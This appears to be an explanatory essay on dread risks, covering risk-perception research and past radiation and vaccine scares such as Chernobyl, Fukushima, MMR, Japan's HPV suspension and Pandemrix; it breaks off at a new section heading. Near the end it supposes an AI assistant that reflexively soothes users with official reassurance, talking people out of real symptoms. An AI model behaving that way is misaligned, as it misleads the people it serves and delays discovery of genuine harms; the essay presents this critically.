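# How AI assistants handle public dread risks such as radiation and vaccine fears

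## What makes a hazard a dread risk?

A dread risk is a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic or fatal, and that they fear more than its death toll predicts. Nuclear accidents are the standard example. Psychologists have studied such fears since the 1970s as part of risk perception, or how large and how acceptable people judge a danger to be, rather than its measured size. People now also bring these fears to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many already consult about their health.

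A parent with a clinic appointment next week asks an assistant whether the vaccine causes autism. A tenant whose landlord has rented the roof to a phone company asks whether the mast causes cancer. The questions are alike, although the science behind the answers has almost nothing in common. Neither person can see the feared hazard acting on the body. The harm would be serious and might take years to show. Someone else, a health ministry or a landlord, made the decision or is pressing for it. People usually ask only whether the harm happens at all, but each question also includes how likely it is.

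Absolute risk, the chance that something happens, should be distinguished from relative risk, which is how many times more likely it is in one group than in another. If an exposure raised the yearly chance of an illness from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the relative risk would be 2. A newspaper could truthfully report that the exposure doubles the danger, though the absolute risk would still be 2 in 100,000.

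The word "radiation" in the tenant's question is also ambiguous. Ionising radiation, such as X-rays and gamma rays, has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms and damage DNA directly. Phones, Wi-Fi and masts give off radiofrequency fields, which are non-ionising. These fields have too little energy to do that, and their established effect at high levels is heating. Even specialists group the two kinds together. In *Radiation knowledge and anxiety levels among residents*, Guo, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used a seven-question radiation test that covers both hospital CT scans and mobile phones. The 751 people who took it, all living within 30 kilometres of the Sanmen nuclear plant in China, got 39% of the answers right. Better-educated residents scored higher but were more anxious about the plant, so ignorance alone seems a poor explanation of the fear.

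### How psychologists measured dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether people respond to qualities of a hazard other than the number of people it kills. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study in an online survey of 75 American adults in August 2013.

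Some participants began by judging the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scaled the others from there, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk on voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
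- how far skill or care can avert the harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Averaging the participants' ratings gives each of the 30 hazards a score on nine qualities, and many of these qualities are correlated. In the 2013 data, the hazards that people dreaded also tended to be the ones they thought fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and hard to control (0.70). Factor analysis finds the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much of the variation among hazards as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. With the scales standardised, the total variance is nine units. The first sum accounted for 4.23 units (47%) and the second for 3.31 (37%). A third would have added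 only 6%, so two scores for each hazard carry most of the information in the original nine.

Slovic's later work named the two factors "dread" and "unknown", and these names are still used. In 2013 the dread factor consisted mainly of gut-level dread, lack of control and the potential to kill many people at once, with fatal outcomes and involuntary exposure contributing somewhat less. The unknown factor consisted of delayed effects, newness and poor understanding. These groupings are less stable than they appear in textbook diagrams. In 1978 lack of control and involuntary exposure were part of the unknown factor, which accounted for 59% of the variance, while the dread factor accounted for 21%.

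Fox-Glassman and Weber also used the two factors to predict how risky people thought each item was. Higher dread scores went with higher perceived risk, while higher unknown scores went with lower perceived risk, by about the same amount. This gives little support to the idea of "fear of the unknown", as does the fact that handguns, which people understand well, ranked riskiest of all.

### Nuclear power, X-rays and vaccinations

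Slovic and colleagues soon gave the same list to other groups. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while Active Club members ranked it eighth. All three groups thought vaccinations were relatively safe. Experts rated some risks lower than these groups did and others higher. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) sums up the surveys by saying that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally out of the ground, as more risky.

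X-rays, radon and nuclear waste all expose people to ionising radiation. If the physics set off the dread, people would fear all three. The 2013 ratings show where nuclear power and X-rays part company, with vaccinations alongside:

| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 20 |
| Gut-level dread (7 = most) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
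| Kills many at once (7 = most) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Involuntary (7 = most) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.80 |
| Controllable (7 = most) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| Unknown to those exposed (7 = most) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 4.27 |
| Unknown to science (7 = most) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.68 |

Nuclear power is a dread risk on every count. It came second of the 30 items for perceived risk, behind handguns, and no other item had a higher dread rating. Vaccination is hardly a dread risk on these averages, and shared 23rd place with X-rays, bicycles and antibiotics. But the last two rows of its profile show that respondents thought its risks were far better known to science than to the people getting the injections. The gap was 1.59 points, against an average of about 0.6 across the 30 items, though antibiotics and food colouring had slightly wider gaps. A parent who asks about autism is an example of that gap, and fears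 a specific outcome that a general question about "vaccinations" may not bring to mind.

Hazards' positions on this map also change over time. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on the unknown factor while remaining the most dreaded. Vaccinations had risen on both factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber link that rise to loud public questioning of vaccines, even though the vaccines had become safer. They warn that both samples are too small for more than a rough comparison.

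### How much the two factors explain

In the 2013 data, the psychometric model's nine scales accounted for 82% of the differences in perceived risk among the hazards, and the two factors alone accounted for 60%. The model's most persistent critic is Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics. According to *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, the model explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk, and seems more powerful only because the analysis uses averages.

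To illustrate the objection, suppose that a quarter of the variation in individual ratings lies between hazards, and the rest comes from chance and from people disagreeing with each other. Averaging over participants removes most of that remainder. A model that captures 80% of the differences between the averages then looks very accurate, but it explains only 20% of the variation in individual ratings (80% of a quarter). The 2013 participants did disagree about perceived risk, scoring 0.37 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

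*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), a study in Santiago, Chile, tested how much of the drop comes from averaging. Researchers who stopped averaging had usually also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, and in the Santiago data each change lowered the explained variance by a similar amount. So both percentages can be right, for different questions. The psychometric map is a decent guide to why nuclear power alarms a population more than bicycles do, but a poor guide to why one tenant lies awake over the mast and the neighbour does not.

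*The Perception of Science, Risk and Nuclear Energy* (Gilli, Bull and colleagues, 2024) reports an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency survey in which women, younger people and people on the political left tended to rate risks higher. The questionnaire went out largely through nuclear networks, so the 2,008 respondents were not a representative sample, and as a group they rated nuclear risks particularly low.

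That last result fits another of Sjöberg's arguments. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) argues that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. If so, both their jobs and their knowledge may lead radiation experts to rate the risk of nuclear power as low. Sjöberg also holds that researchers have measured dread badly, and that dread and novelty explain little of perceived risk. In the 2013 data, however, newer hazards seemed riskier when the other eight scales were held constant. That regression is too fragile to rely on, though, because it has nine overlapping predictors and only 30 hazards.

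### Where the dread comes from

One proposed source is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how dangerous something is by how bad it feels. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reports Slovic's view that relying on emotion often works well. In the 1978 ratings, gut-level dread correlated at 0.64 with perceived risk, which fits the idea. If a single feeling shaped every judgement, frightening technologies should also seem less useful, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 items. Different participants rated risk and benefit, so this result does not settle whether the two judgements are related within one person.

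Probability neglect is the tendency to focus on a vivid outcome and overlook its likelihood. None of the nine scales measures how often a mishap happens (the last measures only how deadly it would be), yet together they predict average perceived risk very well. This suggests probability neglect but doesn't prove it, because likelihood could be correlated with the qualities the scales do measure. As an everyday contrast, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, cites an estimate that preventable medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and notes that few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this.

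People also seem to worry less about natural hazards than artificial ones. Radon worries them less than nuclear waste does, and Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, names "Tampering with Nature" as an important factor in whether people accept a technology. Artificiality can't be the only factor, since people fear X-ray machines less than reactors, though both are equally artificial. In explaining this difference, Slovic adds trust to the factors that make a risk acceptable, and most patients have some trust in the person operating the machine.

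The remaining mechanism works between people. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In their framework, news outlets, officials, campaigners and ordinary conversation pass on signals about a hazard and can strengthen or weaken them, and people's reactions then do further harm. The 2013 survey gives this mixed support. It ran weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco, and participants rated general aviation two points nearer the "catastrophic" end than the 1978 group had. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that fresh news of crashes played a part. But general aviation mostly means private flying, and the rating for nuclear power moved about half a point away from "catastrophic", only two years after the Fukushima accident.

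### Road deaths after September 11

People dispute whether dread is an error or a legitimate value, but it can do harm when it drives people from a smaller danger to a larger one. The best-known example comes from Gigerenzer's study of American travel after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic, to mean unlikely events that kill many people at once. He hypothesized that Americans flew less after the attacks, that some of them drove instead, and that more people died on the roads as a result.

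After the September 11 attacks, passenger miles by air fell 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December, compared with the same months of 2000. Gigerenzer used road traffic figures to test whether people drove more. Before the attacks, miles driven in 2001 were 0.9% higher than a year earlier. In the last three months of 2001 they were 2.8% higher, and 5.2% higher on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place. The growth stayed high for about a year and then faded.

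To estimate the extra road deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because crashes in 2001 were already slightly above average. Compared with that baseline, there were 317 extra fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 more from January to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, these 1,505 crashes come to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes.

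Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed the data for the first three months and found no significant national rise in either driving or road deaths. They make a good case against the driving figures. American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so a rise of just under 3% in late 2001 was close to normal, as *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) explains. Su and colleagues did find more road deaths in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with more fatal accidents involving alcohol or drugs, and concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

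Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) compared changes in driving and traffic deaths across states after the September 11 attacks. Monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles after the attacks, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The increase was largest in states with many highways and cars, while closeness to New York mattered less. Deaths rose where driving rose. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions. They estimated a larger toll than Gigerenzer's, with 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all.

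A comment on Gigerenzer's first, three-month analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the possibility of an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Nobody has a record of which people died after choosing to drive instead of fly. New airport security also made flying slower, which could have led people to drive even if they felt no dread. Gigerenzer's surplus is about 4% of the roughly 3,000 fatal crashes in a normal month, but driving rose only about two percentage points faster than before the attacks. Unless the added miles were unusually deadly, worse driving probably accounts for some of the deaths. It seems likely that Americans died on the roads because of the attacks, but it is much less certain that 1,595 did or that dread was the only reason.

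Fear does not always have this result. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. In London, after the bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than past trends predicted and 10.6% more cycling. Car casualties did not rise, but there were 214 more cyclist casualties, mostly injuries, than expected in the second half of the year, an increase of 15.4%. In 2004, cycling in London caused roughly one death per 6.5 million trips, about 16 times the rate on the Underground.

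## What happened in past radiation and vaccine scares?

Radiation and vaccine scares have caused the same kind of harm as the extra road deaths after September 11, and researchers have measured some of that harm better. In several scares, trying to avoid the hazard hurt people more than the hazard did. In others, the public had good reason to worry. Officials had declared a vaccine, a fallout cloud or a food safe, and some people who trusted them fell ill or died.

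### Pregnancies ended after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout drifted across Europe. People in Greece received less than 1 millisievert (mSv), a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body. Natural background radiation gives people roughly 2 to 3 mSv every year. Rumours and conflicting reports still spread, and some pregnant women had abortions because they feared the fallout had harmed the fetus.

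*The victims of chernobyl in Greece* (Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues, 1987) gives the best-known estimate of how many women in Greece had abortions because they feared radiation from Chernobyl. Greek births fell sharply in January 1987, and the missing births implied that 23% of early pregnancies had ended in abortion. Japan's Ministry of the Environment still cites this figure in *Psychological Effects* (2013) as an example of the damage that excessive fear of radiation can do.

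An estimate based on births can't distinguish abortions from postponed conceptions. Most babies born in January 1987 were conceived between about 10 April and 10 May 1986, so some couples may have heard about Chernobyl and decided to wait. Many Italians seem to have done this. According to *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990), the birth rate there fell by 7.2% in February 1987, but births rose by 4.8% from April to June. The six-month total was 264,241 births, against an expected 263,659.

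In *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986*, Melikhova (2013) rejects the idea that the Chernobyl accident raised abortion rates. Of fifteen affected European countries, only Greece and Slovakia recorded a significant increase in 1986, and both legalised abortion that year. Legalisation brings hidden abortions into the official count, but it does not easily explain a sudden drop in births in one month. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) also describes a Danish rise that was largest where radiation had increased most. Fear probably did lead some women in Greece to end wanted pregnancies, but the 23% estimate is more likely too high than too low.

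Little evidence supports much larger claims about abortions after Chernobyl. VICE's headline, *why hundreds of thousands of women ended their pregnancies after chernobyl*, is hard to reconcile with Melikhova's figures, which show no significant rise in abortions in Soviet Ukraine or Belarus, or in the five most contaminated Soviet regions.

### The evacuation around Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors suffered severe core damage. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, but let them leave if they wished. The nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma were in this outer ring. Within two weeks all of them had evacuated their residents, partly because staff feared radiation and partly because food, fuel and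 medicine were running short.

Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed the 328 people who were living in five nursing homes when the earthquake struck. Their death rate was 2.68 times the rate before the disaster. Three homes evacuated without government help and moved their residents 300 kilometres or more to places that were not ready for them, where they slept on thin floor mattresses and had no medical supplies for three days. The death rate did not rise at another home, which had its own medical service and moved its residents only once, with government support.

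In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation ... Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) examined whether staying would have been safer. They compared the risks of evacuation and radiation by the days of life that people could expect to lose from each, studying 191 residents and 184 staff at three of the nursing homes.

| Scenario | Expected loss of life (days, whole group) |
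|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, as happened (residents) | 11,000 |
| Nobody leaves, everyone receives 100 mSv in the first year | 5,800 |
| Nobody leaves, everyone receives 20 mSv in the first year | 1,100 |
| Evacuation three months later, to homes that are ready | 27 |

Residents who were evacuated rapidly lost about 58 days of life on average. Murakami and colleagues chose their assumptions so as not to overstate the danger of evacuation or understate that of radiation, which makes the gap between the two more convincing. At two homes in the nearby city of Soma that did not evacuate, the death rate in the first 90 days was about 2.5 times what it had been before the disaster. In the evacuated homes, it was about eight times the earlier rate. The earthquake and its aftermath therefore explain part of the toll, and the move explains most of the rest. *Public health after a nuclear disaster*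 also describes a larger study of 1,215 residents of care facilities, in which those who moved had 3.37 times the mortality of those who stayed.

The toll for the whole prefecture is much less certain. Fukushima Prefecture's *Damage caused by the earthquake and tsunami* lists 2,350 "disaster-related deaths" as of November 2025, more than the 1,831 people whom the disaster killed directly. These people died later from indirect causes, such as stress and declining health while living as evacuees. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, note that the category is legal, not medical. Bereaved families have to apply, and local committees decide without uniform standards. The total may miss some deaths, and it also includes people who fled the tsunami rather than the nuclear accident.

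The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, has found no health damage among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. According to the UN Information Service (2021), the committee also believes that sensitive screening explains the many thyroid cancers doctors have found in local children. Campaigners dispute this, including Beyond Nuclear in *UN report claiming no connection between thyroid cancer and Fukushima disaster not credible* (2021). Leaving is one reason why doses stayed low, so comparing zero radiation deaths with the toll of 2,350 does not show that nobody should have left. The case against the evacuation is strong for frail people in the outer ring, but weaker for healthy families close to the plant.

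### Power lines and phone masts

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper published a study of children who had died of cancer around Denver, Colorado. These children were more likely than a comparison group to have lived near electrical wiring that could carry high currents. The researchers estimated the magnetic fields from the layout of the wires rather than measuring them inside the homes. Americans were already uneasy about invisible fields. In December 1976 the journalist Paul Brodeur had caused a national sensation with two *New Yorker* articles on microwaves, according to Microwave News' *IARC*, an archive of reports on radiation and cancer. He later wrote about power lines too.

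People fought new power lines, sued electricity companies and worried about the value of their houses. Utilities buried or rerouted some cables. In 1995 the American Physical Society, the main US association of physicists, said that there was no consistent link between power-line fields and cancer, and that lawsuits and precautions had already cost billions of dollars. That figure is rough because there is no full record of such costs. Later studies kept finding a weak statistical link between strong magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia, without showing that the fields cause it, so the scare was not purely a false alarm.

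Fear of phone masts led to violence in the spring of 2020, when a rumour spread that 5G, the newest kind of mobile network, caused or worsened Covid-19. British ministers called it "dangerous nonsense", but arsonists set fire to dozens of British masts, many of which did not carry 5G, and members of the public threatened telephone engineers in the street. One of the masts served an emergency hospital in Birmingham, at a time when patients could often reach their families only by phone. The phone companies counted the attacks, so the total is fairly reliable. Nobody has shown that anyone died because of a lost connection.

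### The MMR scare

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on twelve children, suggesting that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. British officials insisted that the vaccine was safe and declined to offer separate injections for the three diseases. Many parents did not believe them. Around 2001, 24% thought MMR was riskier than the diseases it prevents, according to *Measles*, a history of low vaccine coverage in Britain. Uptake fell from 92% in early 1995 to 79.9% in 2002–03 (Wise, 2013, *Largest group of children affected by measles outbreak in Wales*).

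The consequences came about a decade later, when those children were at secondary school and measles could spread among them. England and Wales had 2,016 confirmed cases in 2012, the most since 1994. By 18 April 2013, an outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, had reached 808 cases and put 77 people in hospital. The American radio station WRVO (2013) reported more than 1,200 British cases in the first months of that year and linked one death to the Welsh outbreak.

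There is good evidence linking Wakefield's paper to England's measles outbreaks up to 2013. *Measles resurgence in England* (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outbreaks between 2000 and 2013 largely affected children who had missed the vaccine in the years after his paper. A catch-up campaign in 2013 helped stop the spread, and English coverage of the first dose at age five reached 95% in 2016/17, its highest ever.

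Later measles outbreaks are harder to blame on the 1998 *Lancet* paper. Hani and colleagues counted 2,821 confirmed cases in England between October 2023 and September 2024, the largest outbreak in decades. Most were in young children whose parents decided about vaccination long after *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. The most deprived 40% of areas had 63% of the patients, and missed appointments and poor access to clinics could matter as much there as fear of the vaccine.

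The evidence for the Wakefield paper's effect on American opinion is even thinner. The Straits Times' *US loses measles elimination status as cases surge* (2026) reports that the US has lost its measles elimination status and had 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by mid-November, the most since 1991. About one American in three believes that childhood vaccines can cause autism. But *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR* notes that pollsters asked almost nobody about MMR before 1998, so most claims about the paper's effect in the US rest on anecdote.

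### HPV vaccination in Japan

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause of cervical cancer. Japan began paying for HPV vaccination in 2010, and 70–80% of girls aged 12 to 16 got it. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* published a story about a teenager who had trouble walking and doing maths after the injection. Other papers followed with accounts of pain and uncontrollable movements, and videos of affected girls spread online. According to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the government's review committee examined the cases in May and found no sign that the vaccine had caused the symptoms, but suspended the official recommendation in June.

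The HPV vaccine remained available in Japan while the government's recommendation was suspended. Officials described the suspension as temporary, according to *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* (Takahashi, Ichimiya and colleagues, 2025), but it lasted until 2022. The government was therefore telling parents that experts had found no danger while acting as though there might be one. Vaccination coverage fell below 1% within a year. In December 2013 the committee came close to restoring the recommendation, after concluding that the symptoms were real but unrelated to the vaccine. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", and the plan stalled.

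Simms and colleagues, in *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan*, used a computer model of infection, screening and disease to compare what happened between 2013 and 2019 with a scenario in which vaccine coverage had stayed at 70%. They estimated that the drop in coverage would lead to 24,600 to 27,300 extra cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the lifetimes of women born from 1994 to 2007. Restoring coverage in 2020, with catch-up injections for those who had missed out, would have prevented 3,000 to 3,400 of these deaths.

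These are forecasts, and most of the deaths lie decades ahead, so better screening or late vaccination could still reduce the toll. But there are reasons to take them seriously. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* estimates a slightly higher toll using a much simpler method. Doctors have also begun to see the early stages in women from the unvaccinated years, who have more infections with the two most dangerous HPV types and more abnormal smears at 20 and 21, according to *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void*.

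Denmark and Ireland had HPV vaccine scares at about the same time as Japan, with television documentaries about girls who believed the vaccine had made them ill. Coverage fell to 47% in Denmark and 55% in Ireland in 2016. Both governments kept recommending the vaccine and campaigned for it, and by 2024 coverage had recovered to 89% in Denmark and 73% in Ireland, compared with 39% in Japan. The three countries differ in other ways, but Japan's nearly nine years without a recommendation very likely contributed to its lower coverage.

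### Vaccines that did cause harm

On 12 April 1955 American scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was safe and effective, and the government licensed it the same day. Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories, a small Californian company, passed the compulsory safety tests with live virus still in them. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book on the disaster, lists several causes, including that manufacturers did not fully understand the inactivation process.

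About 120,000 children received contaminated doses of Cutter's polio vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that 164 people were severely paralysed and 10 died, including relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, gives the same number of deaths but says 200 people were permanently disabled. There is no serious doubt that the vaccine was the cause. Paralysis usually began in the arm that had received the injection. Idaho had 88 polio cases between April and June, when it typically had about 11, and investigators tied 84 of the 88 to the vaccine. Cutter withdrew the vaccine about two weeks after its launch.

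In 1976 the US government feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 influenza after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford asked every American to get vaccinated, and about 45 million did. Within weeks doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the programme in December. The vaccine had caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all, and the pandemic never came. Researchers have since disagreed about the size of the increase, but their re-analyses still found one.

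Pandemrix was the next swine flu vaccine to cause trouble. Over 30 million people, mostly in Europe, received it during the 2009 pandemic, and European health authorities recommended it as safe. In some children and teenagers, it triggered narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. A Finnish neurologist suspected the connection in December 2009, and colleagues discussed it in February 2010. The public first heard about it in August 2010, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. Even so, Britain used Pandemrix again the following winter because it was short of seasonal flu vaccine.

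A study of the whole Finnish population, *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in ... Childhood Narcolepsy*, found that vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 had 12.7 times the risk of narcolepsy of unvaccinated people the same age. In absolute terms, this was about one extra case per 16,000 people vaccinated. The two figures imply that only about 1 in 190,000 would have developed narcolepsy in the same eight months without the vaccine.

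Few doubt the link is real, but estimates of its size depend on the method. After the news broke, doctors may have diagnosed vaccinated children sooner than others, which would inflate the result. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* reports a pooled relative risk of 14.3 when cases were dated from the first symptoms and 5.0 when they were dated from diagnosis. In England the extra risk was 1.9 cases per 100,000 doses, about a third of the Finnish figure.

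AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine is the most recent example. Britain began giving it in January 2021, and by March several European countries had paused it after reports of unusual blood clots in people with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. On 18 March the EU's medicines regulator called the vaccine safe and effective but continued to investigate the clots. On 7 April it listed them as a very rare side effect. The same day British officials reported 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses, or about 4 cases per million, and advised that adults under 30 should have a different vaccine. The estimate later rose to about 20 per million for people under 50, as doctors learned what to look for. For older people, who were far more likely to die of Covid-19, the vaccine remained much the safer choice. The pauses may have led to deaths by delaying vaccination,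 but there is no firm estimate of how many.

### Fallout and British beef

Soviet officials said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident for almost three days, and admitted it only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. They evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the reactor, about 36 hours after the explosion. On 1 May, children marched in the usual parade in Kyiv. Families in Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia went on drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005, more than 6,000 people who had been children or teenagers at the time of the accident had developed thyroid cancer, and most of them survived. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and screening found other cases, but scientists attribute a large share to the milk.

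Warnings about these cancers also met official doubt. In 1992, when doctors in Belarus reported a sharp rise, some foreign specialists suggested better screening was the cause. By 1996, international agencies had accepted the link to radiation. UNSCEAR now attributes a similar rise at Fukushima to screening, and this time the explanation is probably correct because the doses were much lower. Still, people who remember Belarus have reason to want more evidence than the committee's assurance.

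British ministers made a smaller mistake about Chernobyl. In early May 1986 they told Parliament that the fallout posed no risk to health in Britain. Six weeks later the government stopped farmers in Cumbria and north Wales from selling sheep whose meat contained too much radioactive caesium. It expected the ban to last three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. There is no evidence that the meat made anyone ill, but sheep farmers lost income and much of their faith in government scientists.

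The same government was soon giving assurances about beef. Vets had identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1989 an expert committee judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the chief medical officer said British beef was safe for everyone to eat. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras.

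On 20 March 1996 the government told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that the most likely cause was BSE. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain, a reliable count because the illness is so distinctive. Tests on stored appendixes suggest that about 1 Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein, but nobody knows how many of them will fall ill. The public inquiry into BSE concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. The government had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent panic, but the inquiry found that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". The MMR scare began less than two years after the 1996 announcement, which probably made it harder for officials to defend the vaccine.

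### How quickly the harm came to light

Officials were wrong in all of these last cases, but they took very different lengths of time to find out and say so.

| Hazard | First exposure | Alarm among doctors or scientists | Officials acted on the harm or accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine | April 1955 | April 1955 | April 1955 |
| Swine flu vaccine | October 1976 | November 1976 | December 1976 |
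| Pandemrix | October 2009 | December 2009 | August 2010 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | January 2021 | March 2021 | April 2021 |
| Chernobyl iodine | April 1986 | 1992 | 1996 |
| BSE in food | 1980s | By 1990 | March 1996 |

Vaccine harms were found fastest because the injection has a date, the illness usually follows within weeks, and health services keep records of both. Once doctors suspected a problem, they could estimate the risk by comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. They did this within weeks for AstraZeneca and in about two years for Pandemrix. Cancer from fallout takes years to appear, and the human form of BSE takes about a decade, so an early statement that nobody has fallen ill is very weak evidence that such slow hazards are harmless.

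The number of people observed matters as much as the length of time. If none of the 5,000 people in a trial develops a particular illness, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or about 1 in 1,700 (the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by dividing three by the number of people). A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a risk of 1 in 16,000, as with Pandemrix. Its makers and the regulators could truthfully say that they had seen no narcolepsy, because they had not yet observed enough children. By the time of the Japanese scare, in contrast, tens of millions of people had received HPV vaccines, and safety committees had looked for serious harm and found none. The MMR scare fits this pattern less well, because the largest studies of autism came after it began.

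The public could not easily see this difference. In both cases, worried parents described sick children, and officials replied that there was no evidence of a link. "No evidence" can mean either that researchers have looked hard and found nothing or that nobody has looked.

Today's AI assistants did not exist during any of the failed reassurances, but we can work out how one that had learned simply to calm people would have responded. Suppose a parent in Finland had asked in March 2010 why a recently vaccinated teenager kept falling asleep in class. Neurologists were already discussing a possible link to the vaccine, but no public document mentioned it. An assistant that answered vaccine worries with the official position would have said, truthfully, that no evidence linked the vaccine to sleep problems, and the parent might have waited months to see a doctor. Doctors discovered the narcolepsy,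 the nerve damage of 1976 and the Cutter polio cases because patients came in with odd symptoms and someone reported them. An assistant that talked thousands of such people out of their suspicions would have delayed the discovery of the harm, even though its answers would have matched every official source until officials changed their position.

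## How dangerous are these hazards, and how sure is the science?

An accurate reply to the parent in Finland would have had to say that researchers had done little yet to look for a link. Replies to fears about radiation, phone masts and today's vaccines also need to estimate the risk and describe the evidence behind the estimate. The type of evidence differs among the three. Scientists know that high doses of ionising radiation cause cancer, and they extrapolate from those to estimate the effect of small doses. They have never established that radiofrequency fields, such as those from phone masts, cause cancer at all. For vaccines, they have followed more than a million children and counted those who fell ill.

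### Low doses of ionising radiation

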